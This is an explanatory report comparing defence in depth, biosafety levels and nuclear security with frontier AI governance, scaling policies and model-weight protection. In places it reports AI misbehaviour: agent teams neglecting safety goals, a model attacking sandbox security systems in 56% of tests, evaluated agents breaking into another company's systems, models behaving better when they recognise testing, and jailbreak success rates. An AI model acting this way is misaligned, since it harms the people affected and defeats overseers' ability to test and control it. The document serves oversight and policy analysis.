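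In *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024), Google's quantum team showed that each increase of two in code distance cut the error rate on its Willow chip by a factor of 2.14. The rate fell to 0.143% per correction cycle at distance 7, with 101 qubits. A year later, a team at the University of Science and Technology of China reported a factor of 1.4 on its own chip. If Google's factor held at larger distances, the error rate would be about 0.067% at distance 9 and about one error in a million cycles at distance 27, with 1,457 qubits.

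That projection assumes that errors stay independent. To look for a limit, Google's team ran a simpler code, which corrects only one of the two kinds of qubit error, up to distance 29. The error rate stopped falling at about 1 in 10 billion per cycle, because roughly once an hour a burst of errors hit too many qubits at once for the code to correct. Correlated errors like these add a constant to the formula that doesn't shrink as *d* grows. An earlier Google chip had a floor of about 1 in a million, which the team attributed to radiation such as cosmic rays. The engineers lowered it by changing the chip so that an impact did less damage to neighbouring qubits, rather than by adding qubits. They didn't know what caused the remaining bursts.

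### When more guards make a site less secure

Layers against attackers are harder to keep independent than layers against faults. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* points out that fences, alarms and locked doors all serve to detect or delay an intruder, which is useful only if a response follows. All of these layers therefore fail if the response force doesn't come.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards can reduce security, partly because guards can fail together or be the threat themselves. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of secretly working for an attacker, a force of 10 has about a 1% chance of including at least one insider, and a force of 100 has almost a 10% chance. If one insider is enough to defeat the system, the larger force could provide less security.

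Sagan's other two reasons concern how people behave when they know a backup exists. They may shirk, because each assumes someone else will check the alarm. They may also become overconfident and take risks that use up the extra protection. The space shuttle Challenger had two rubber seals in each joint of its booster rockets, and the spare seal reassured managers who had already seen damage to the main one. They launched on a freezing morning in January 1986. The cold stiffened both seals, and seven astronauts died.

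Sagan's case rests on reasoning and accident histories, so a site manager can't use it to work out how many guards are too many. But it does undermine the multiplication in the table above, because adding a layer may raise the 1-in-100 failure rate of the existing ones.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found something close to shirking among AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. The paper compares one agent with a team of nine given the same job. The team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Catching 95% would have cost at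 least $1,445 per patient, so no program could meet both goals, and the finished one showed which goal the agents had sacrificed.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of between 12 and 17 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from tests of a team on a different task.

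Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients, or fix it when they did notice. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for those three behaviours, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. The link was weaker for the news task, where it held consistently for only one model.

Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. This result is the closest to Sagan's, because the reviewers correspond to his extra guards. The best approach was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification first. Nuclear advisers similarly recommended a single management structure for safety and security.

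The comparison with guards is inexact because these agents mostly divided a job instead of duplicating it, and an agent that keeps to its assigned part is, in a sense, following instructions. The tests also covered only Claude models, and each team used a single model.

### Whether AI layers can be independent

The developer of a frontier model usually trains it to refuse dangerous requests, runs separate classifiers that screen requests and answers, and watches accounts for signs of misuse. These three layers can share weaknesses. The developer may build the classifiers from a model related to the one they protect, and train both the model and the classifiers on examples drawn from one list of forbidden topics. If a danger is not on that list, neither is trained to handle it.

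Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared several hundred models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among three wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them, so a developer that uses a competitor's model as a monitor gets less independence than it might expect. Researchers have also found that attacks that defeat one model often work on others. These findings don't provide a figure comparable to the 5% in the reactor example, but they make a figure near zero implausible.

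Attackers make matters worse because they search for whatever defeats all the layers together, whereas a flood reaches the basement switchgear only by chance. The shared fraction then depends on how hard someone is trying, so an engineer can no longer treat it as a fixed property of the equipment and read it from maintenance records.

Theft of the model weights is AI's closest equivalent to the Fukushima tsunami, because one event removes every layer of protection that the developer operates. A thief who runs the stolen model on private machines avoids the classifiers and account monitoring, and can retrain the model to stop refusing.

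Developers can make the layers more independent by adding measures that fail for different reasons, such as checks on who gets access, human review, and controls outside the company on the materials an attacker would need. To measure how much the layers still depend on each other, a developer can test each one with the others switched off, record the share of test attacks that get through, and compare the product of these rates with the failure rate of the whole system. This takes little effort compared with any test a reactor operator could run. But showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one attack in a million succeeds would take about three million test attacks without a success, and the tests would have to resemble the attacks that real adversaries will invent.

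Regulators may find a fixed rule easier to apply than an estimate. They could require a developer to show that an AI system still stops a set list of attacks with any one layer switched off, just as a reactor must survive a pipe break with one safety component out of action. Writing the list and keeping it current would be much harder for attacks on AI than for pipe breaks in reactors.

### Who has to show that the layers are enough

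In the nuclear industry, the operator must prove that an installation is safe. British operators must write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular installation is safe enough for a particular use. The regulator examines the argument and can withhold permission. American operators submit a safety analysis, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether to grant a licence.

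A safety case is reliable only if people have tried hard to find fault with it. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board. The Ministry of Defence had accepted its safety case as finished, but an official inquiry found that many of the hazards in it were still open or unclassified. The writers had assumed from the start that an aircraft with a thirty-year record was safe, and had missed the fire hazard. Touzet and colleagues see a related weakness in the safety cases that researchers now propose for AI, in which the writer argues for a conclusion without setting out to cover every scenario or estimate how likely each one is. Touzet's team wants risk models to supply the evidence, independent experts to audit the models, and a regulator to compare the results with limits set in advance.

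The regulator also needs to be independent. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. By the early 1970s critics were accusing it of playing down its own experts' doubts about emergency cooling. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the development of nuclear power to a separate agency.

Japan's regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a commission appointed by parliament concluded in 2012 that the regulator had come to serve the industry's interests. Both the regulator and Fukushima's operator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. The IAEA's *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems* applies defence in depth to institutions, with industry, regulator and stakeholders as its parts. In those terms,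 if a regulator adopts the operator's view, both can fail from a common cause.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a licensing scheme for frontier AI, modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of compute. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a document stating how the developer may deploy it. Permission has to come before training because, unlike a reactor, which is harmless until it has fuel, a model can do harm before release if a thief steals it or its developer uses it internally.

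*Certified Safe* supports using aircraft certification as a model by citing a count of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That count leaves out the 346 people who died in Indonesia and Ethiopia in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the Federal Aviation Administration had certified after delegating much of the work to Boeing. *Certified Safe* acknowledges other difficulties with its proposal, including that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements that would make an AI model safe to release, or reliable experiments to test each one, and that a threshold based on compute may catch harmless models.

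Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops Claude, put forward a looser version in November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in more detail:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
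- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A much more capable model would have to wait before the company could use it to improve later models.
- The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

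The wait would be 60 to 90 days, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily. Amodei argues that voluntary measures can't be enough, because a single company that defects puts everyone at risk. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for companies to prove that their protective measures work before crossing each new capability threshold, which is closer to a reactor operator's burden of proof. Amodei's plan would let the government block a model, but this power is weaker than a licence requirement if the regulator has to justify using it.

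David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of testing and audits, but the makers of many small custom models can't. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks had told the companies in September to slow down on their own if they wished, and to leave the rest to product liability and market pressure.

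The nuclear record gives this objection some support. NuScale, an American designer of small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million preparing its first design for certification, a sum that few newcomers could raise. But Amodei's principles concern frontier models, whose developers already spend heavily on training. The law would cover small custom models only if it were badly drafted. Drafting it well is difficult because, as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that anyone can download and alter. Anthropic might profit from the rules. That is a reason to check which models they cover, but it doesn't show that the tests are unnecessary.

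In its older sense, which fits Japan, "capture" means that a regulator serves the companies it oversees. Evaluators embedded in AI companies run that risk because they work beside the people they judge. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at American power plants since the late 1970s, and it normally reassigns them within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. An AI law could easily copy that rule, but it would be harder to find enough evaluators who understand frontier models and don't expect to work for a company that builds them.

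Congress had passed none of this by early December 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, which focus on transparency, companies' own safety frameworks and incident reporting.

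## Precautions that rise with the hazard level

Layers of protection cost money and slow people down, so few organisations apply all of them to everything. Microbiologists match the protection to the danger of the work, using four biosafety levels. In 2023 Anthropic borrowed the idea for its AI models, and within a year OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar schemes.

### How biologists choose a level

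The head of a laboratory first assesses how easily the agent infects people, how it spreads, how ill it makes them, and whether doctors can treat it. They then assess the procedure, because the same microbe can be far more dangerous in one experiment than in another. A centrifuge can release an aerosol, a mist of droplets fine enough to inhale, and a large culture holds far more virus than a patient's swab. Under American guidance early in the COVID-19 pandemic, laboratories could run routine tests on patients' samples at level 2 but were to grow the virus at level 3.

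| Level | Typical agent | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Hand-washing, no food or drink, work on an open bench |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access; a ventilated cabinet for work that makes aerosols |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | All open work in a cabinet; two sets of self-closing doors; air that flows inward |
| 4 | Ebola virus | Sealed suits with their own air supply, or sealed cabinets; an isolated zone or separate building |

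Each biosafety level keeps the precautions of the one below and combines working practices, equipment and building design. These measures depend on one another. Double doors protect the rest of the building, but they don't protect a worker who opens a tube of tuberculosis bacteria outside the safety cabinet. Before work starts, the head of the laboratory checks that the staff are skilled enough and asks a biosafety specialist to review the plan. If little is known about an agent, the American advice is to start with stricter precautions and relax them when there is better evidence.

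### Who decides and who inspects

Two American agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), publish the levels in a manual called *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, first issued in 1984. The manual is advice and is binding only where another rule relies on it. An institution that takes NIH money for research with recombinant DNA, for example, must have a biosafety committee of at least five people, two of them from outside the institution. A laboratory that holds a "select agent", one of several dozen pathogens and toxins on a government list, must register, have its staff vetted and admit federal inspectors. A private laboratory with no federal money and no select agents mostly chooses its own precautions, within general laws on worker safety.

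Other countries put more of this into law. A British laboratory must notify the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace regulator, before it first works with a dangerous agent, and the regulator can inspect and prosecute. In Canada, a laboratory needs a government licence for most work with microbes that cause human disease.

### The accident record

Nobody knows how often laboratory workers catch infections, because many countries don't require reports and no one has counted the people at risk. Robert Pike, an American microbiologist, collected 4,079 cases from 1930 to 1978, of which 168 were fatal. Fewer than a fifth of the 4,079 infections followed a known accident, which suggests that many workers had inhaled a pathogen without noticing. A later review of published reports from 2000 to 2021 found 309 infected people, eight of whom died, and 16 escapes of pathogens from laboratories.

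The fall is encouraging, but the two searches used different methods. Over those years, laboratories also gained vaccines, better antibiotics and mechanical pipettes, which replaced sucking liquids into a glass tube by mouth. The record can't show how much of the improvement came from the levels, let alone how much each level adds.

Individual escapes are more informative. In 2004 researchers in Beijing treated samples of the SARS virus to kill it and moved them from a level 3 laboratory to an ordinary one. The treatment did not kill all of the virus, and two researchers fell ill. The infection spread to seven other people, including one researcher's mother, who died.

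Three years later, foot-and-mouth disease, which infects cattle and pigs, broke out on farms near Pirbright in southern England. A government-funded institute and a vaccine company there worked with the virus under Britain's strictest rules for animal diseases. Investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked from old drains on the site, and that vehicles had carried contaminated soil past a farm. People at the site had discussed the drains for years without agreeing who would pay to replace them. The ministry that licensed and inspected the site also paid for much of the institute's research, and an official review recommended that the Health and Safety Executive take over the inspections.

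Both sites had a suitable level for the virus. A level describes what a laboratory should have and do, so it does not show whether a drain has cracked or a routine step has failed.

### The levels that AI companies wrote

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, which introduced AI Safety Levels modelled loosely on biosafety levels. Level 1 covered systems with no meaningful chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a chess program, and level 2 covered the chatbots of the time. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or if it could act on its own to a limited degree. Anthropic did not define level 4 but promised to do so before training a level 3 model.

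At first the company used "level" both for models and for the protections around them. In October 2024 it limited the word to the protections and introduced separate capability thresholds for the models. Biologists make the same distinction when they sort microbes into risk groups and laboratories into biosafety levels.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic first activated level 3 in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help someone with basic training make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, though it had not established this. It therefore chose the stricter level, as a biologist would for a poorly understood microbe, and added classifiers to screen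 conversations and tighter controls on the model weights.

Eight days before the activation, Anthropic narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that large-scale misuse was more likely to come from a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past a model's refusals, than from theft. That is plausible for weapons made by amateurs, but it is a bad sign when a company narrows a standard a week before having to meet it.

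OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, graded four kinds of danger from low to critical. OpenAI could release a model only if the risk left after protections was medium or lower. In April 2025 the company reduced the scheme to two levels, High and Critical, and three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It also stopped tracking persuasion and allowed itself to loosen its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protections. It was still using the High and Critical levels in September 2026.

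Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protections. In February 2025 the company added a warning that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other developers did. The third version, from September 2025, added harmful manipulation, a danger similar to the one OpenAI had dropped five months earlier.

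All three companies now set a separate threshold for each kind of danger, so a single AI model can need the strictest precautions for hacking and ordinary ones for biology. A laboratory, by contrast, has one level for a given piece of work.

### One model from test to release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through every step in August and September 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, which was still in development. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

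OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

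Specialists then tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. It built one attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

That rating requires protections both during development and before release, and OpenAI planned for two routes to harm. The first is a malicious user, against whom OpenAI strengthened the usual layers of refusals, classifiers and account monitoring. In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, so about one in twelve got past the first layer. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

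The second route is the model itself acting without permission. OpenAI added monitors that read Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. It also gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard tasks in a simulation where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test after AI agents under evaluation broke into another company's systems in July. It also paused some training for two weeks after the break-in, and restarted one large run only on 28 August, under stricter requirements.

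OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company decided the protections were sufficient and released Astra on 3 September. That was 27 days after the first warning. A small group of testers got access to the most advanced hacking abilities first. OpenAI had outsiders attack its protections, but it set the threshold, ran the tests and made the decision itself.

Reports conflict on who makes these judgements inside OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks at the end of July, about a week before the Astra warning. OpenAI denies this, saying that the team still exists and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams now hold the separate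 responsibilities. This arrangement can work if the head of safety has time to look across all three areas, but outsiders can't tell whether that is the case.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in the same week. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, which puts it over the company's first biological threshold. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that it fell short of the second, the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. The company released a version with strict protections to everyone and one with looser protections to vetted users. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined the model's ability to speed up AI research. Laboratories with select agents can't choose their inspectors, but Anthropic reportedly left the UK's AI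 Security Institute out of pre-release testing of one of its models for the first time, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

### Measuring an ability that already exists

A microbiologist usually knows a pathogen's risk group before ordering a sample, whereas an AI developer finds out what a model can do after training it.

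Anthropic's first policy dealt with this by leaving a margin. The company would test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute combines training compute with improvements in algorithms. The tests were supposed to give a warning while the model's effective compute was still a sixth of the dangerous level. A model that passed could grow fourfold before its next test and still be below that level by a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4).

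In the policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) lists several failures it found in October 2024. Its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, and its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. Some tests also left out basic techniques that a determined attacker would use, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, so they may have understated what the model could do. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it removed the fixed margin from the policy.

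A model also becomes more capable after the test when someone gives it better tools or instructions, whereas microbes in a freezer stay much the same for years. Models may recognise that they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust.

The hardest threshold to measure has been the one for automated AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a company meets the threshold if AI could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the rate of progress, so that two years' progress takes one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

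In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if AI only offsets a slowdown elsewhere. For example, if progress would have halved without AI and AI keeps it steady, that does not meet the threshold.

Four months later Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company says it based this decision on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about that too. Forecasting is closer to what biologists do, because it lets a company prepare before a dangerous model exists. But outsiders can repeat a test more easily than they can check a company's expectations about its own future models.

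Biologists who alter a microbe may also not know how dangerous it is until they have made it. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had added one gene to the mousepox virus, in the hope of making mice infertile. The new virus killed even vaccinated mice, which the researchers learned only after making it. The contrast with AI is therefore weaker for engineered microbes than for natural ones. It still holds, because most laboratory work involves agents that are already classified, and biologists can start from what they know of the parent microbe. Every frontier model is new, and developers can infer less about it from its predecessor.

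### Commitments that companies have weakened

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. Its changelog gives an unusually frank account of how the promises have changed.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full testing every six months instead of every three | Frequent deadlines left too little time for thorough tests |
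| March 2025 | No promise to define the tests for the next level in advance | Abilities don't fall naturally into levels |
| May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Theft matters less than jailbreaks for this danger |
| February 2026 | No unconditional promise to hold back a model without adequate protections | A company that pauses alone may leave the least careful in front |
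| July 2026 | Complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | Some of the contents are too sensitive |

The most important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if other developers do not. For automated AI research, it recommends that developers show that even thieves backed by a leading state could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to attempt ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, and publish what it finds, but it does not guarantee that this will be enough.

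Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all of them have strong protections and it does not. Neither condition covers a close race against one careless rival, which is probably the most likely case and the most dangerous. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This shows that the company is willing to stop, but the pause is voluntary, so Anthropic can end it whenever it chooses.

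Anthropic also stopped writing fixed lists of protections for future levels, which it had found "overly rigid". It now says developers should make a strong argument that the risk is low. The World Health Organization made a similar change in 2020, when it stopped organising its biosafety manual around the four levels. It was concerned that laboratories were choosing a level from a list of microbes without assessing the work, and that some countries were building expensive facilities they couldn't maintain. However, the WHO manual still sets core requirements for every laboratory. Without a minimum list, an argument is harder for an outsider to check, and Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good one.

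In exchange, the company committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, and to getting an outside review if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits important information. Anthropic also publishes safety goals and grades itself on them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one in October 2026, nearly three months early, by building an automated system to search for jailbreaks. The goal was for this system to match or beat the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme.

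In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI welcome the reports but note that these still rely largely on what the company says about itself. They worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make promises it won't keep. That is a fair judgement of Anthropic, but it also means that the 2023 promise was worth less than it appeared when other companies were copying it.

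### Guidance that later became law

The obvious objection to these schemes is that companies write their own levels. Biologists have written many of theirs too, but usually through a public agency or a funder that did not profit from the experiment. The people who apply biosafety rules are also exposed to the laboratory's hazards, whereas an AI developer's staff face no special danger from releasing a model and may lose money by delaying it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one designated officer make the final decision on a risk report. The board and an independent trust are informed afterwards, unless the case depends on comparisons with rivals' models. An American university's biosafety committee, by contrast, includes at least two outsiders from the start.

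Anthropic largely accepts the objection. It writes in its policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably through oversight by third parties, who would decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. Amodei adds that voluntary standards spread in the meantime, because job candidates and customers reward them and competitors then copy them. The similar schemes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind support this, but escape clauses have spread too. Since early 2025, all three companies have made some of their precautions depend on what their rivals do.

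Defenders of company levels can also point out that biology's levels began as guidance. In 1976 NIH issued four levels of physical containment for recombinant DNA research, which applied only to work it funded. Britain made notification of dangerous pathogens compulsory in 1981, after a photographer in Birmingham died of smallpox that almost certainly came from a university laboratory in the building where she worked. The United States began to regulate transfers of select agents in the 1990s, after a man bought plague bacteria by post with no legitimate need for them. It greatly extended the rules after the anthrax attacks of 2001. Guidance gave legislators something to build on, but they acted only after someone had been hurt or frightened. The American rules still don't cover some private laboratories.

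Under California's SB 53, the state can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published safety framework. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic handles such legal duties in separate compliance documents, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy is not automatically a breach of the law.

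## Protection against theft and insiders

Locking a laboratory or being cautious about releasing an AI model achieves little if someone steals the microbe or the model. Nuclear regulators have worked on this problem for decades, and they start by describing who might attempt a theft.

### The attacker a nuclear plant must repel

American nuclear power plants must be able to defeat an attacking force specified by the government, called the design basis threat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases it on the methods of real terrorist groups and keeps the details secret. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control* describes it in outline as a well-trained paramilitary force with automatic weapons and explosives. The NRC revised the threat after the attacks of September 2001. In 2007 it added attackers who split into teams and enter from several directions,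 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*.

The operator then builds protection to match, and much of it depends on timing. If attackers need eight minutes to get from the outer fence to the cooling pumps, and guards need five minutes to get into position, the alarm must sound within the first three minutes for the guards to arrive in time.

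Mock attacks test whether a plant's security plan works. The commission has staged them regularly since 1991, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, and a 2005 law requires one at each plant at least every three years. In 37 of the first 81 exercises, inspectors found a weakness that could have let real attackers damage the reactor core, even though the plants had known the date months ahead. This poor record is a good argument for the exercises, because the plants had approved security plans.

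The method also depends on an honest description of the attacker. In *Nuclear Power Plants*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the first revision. NRC staff had dropped some weapons from their draft after the industry objected. The auditors thought this made it look as if the commission had asked what plants could reasonably defend against rather than what terrorists might bring.

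The description also goes out of date. Case Lackner and Kara (2025) warn in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* that an AI model could combine licence applications, court records and satellite images to identify a vulnerable plant, or write tailored messages to recruit an employee. Some of the experts they consulted pointed out that older software can also sift large amounts of data, so it is unclear how much the newest models add.

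### People who already have a pass

Because fences don't stop employees, American nuclear plants check applicants' identity, work history, criminal record and finances, and give them psychological and drug tests. They also train supervisors to report worrying behaviour by employees. Sites with nuclear weapons or bomb-grade material add the two-person rule. Nobody may be alone with the weapons or material, and each of the two people must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

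Like other layers of protection, the two people can fail together, because friends may conspire and a bored partner may stop watching.

An engineer at Luch, a nuclear institute near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium over several months in 1992. He took a little at a time because he knew the institute wrote off small losses as normal waste, and the institute didn't notice. Police found the uranium by chance when they arrested him with acquaintances who had stolen some batteries.

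### Dangerous pathogens and the anthrax letters

The American select agent rules apply similar controls to the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. A laboratory must register and name an official responsible for compliance. The FBI checks everyone who will have access against criminal, immigration and other databases, and the law bars fugitives, users of illegal drugs and people with serious convictions, among others. The laboratory must also keep an inventory and report any theft, loss or release. The inventory is the weakest of these controls, because a thief can take an amount of a pathogen too small for anyone to notice and grow more.

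Most of the rules date from after autumn 2001, when someone posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI spent years investigating one scientist, whom the government later cleared and compensated. The FBI then concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, had sent the letters alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

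That evidence is still disputed. The FBI used genetic markers to link the spores to a flask that Ivins kept, but more than 100 people had access to it. A National Academy of Sciences panel found in 2011 that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. Some of Ivins's former colleagues doubt that he could have dried so many spores at the institute without anyone noticing.

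If the FBI was right, the culprit was a man whose job was to work with anthrax and who at first helped investigators analyse the letters. He had no criminal convictions, so he would probably have passed today's database check. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists who read his medical records concluded that his history should have disqualified him and that the army had failed to look into it. Since 2012, laboratories with the most dangerous agents have had to judge each person's suitability and watch for later changes. This is a better control, but it relies on colleagues to report one another. Even if the FBI named the wrong man, few laboratories held the strain found in the letters, so an insider somewhere is still the most likely source.

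### Five security levels for model weights

Model weights are usually the most valuable thing to steal from an AI company. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million and nearly $200 million for two leading models of the time. Running a stolen copy cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal AI model weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. The experts scored how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, and RAND defined five security levels to match.

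| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states' ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Leading states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

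These levels are possible design basis threats, but no government has told any company which one to choose. The evidence for the upper levels is also weaker. The experts largely agreed about what amateurs and criminals can do, but much less about what states can do, since states' best operations seldom become public. They agreed that insiders are a serious risk.

Companies say more about their security targets than about the level they have reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, gives only a personal estimate of the level reached because there is no public information about it. Anthropic says that it meets its own level 3 standard, which is on a different scale from RAND's. That standard has excluded sophisticated insiders since May 2025, so it requires less protection against insiders than RAND's level 3. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework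 recommends RAND's level 2 for most dangers and level 3 or 4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. OpenAI describes its security requirements in its own terms.

Outside assessors have little evidence of how well AI companies protect their model weights. Commercial auditors certify the companies against general business standards, which weren't designed to address theft by states, and no regulator stages mock thefts of weights. RAND judged in 2024 that adequate security would require far more investment than companies were on course to make.

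Time is another obstacle to Level 5, which depends on purpose-built data centres and on hardware that a company must order years in advance. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after first warning that the model might have Critical hacking abilities. A company that starts building only after such a warning will be years late.

### Two incidents in autumn 2026

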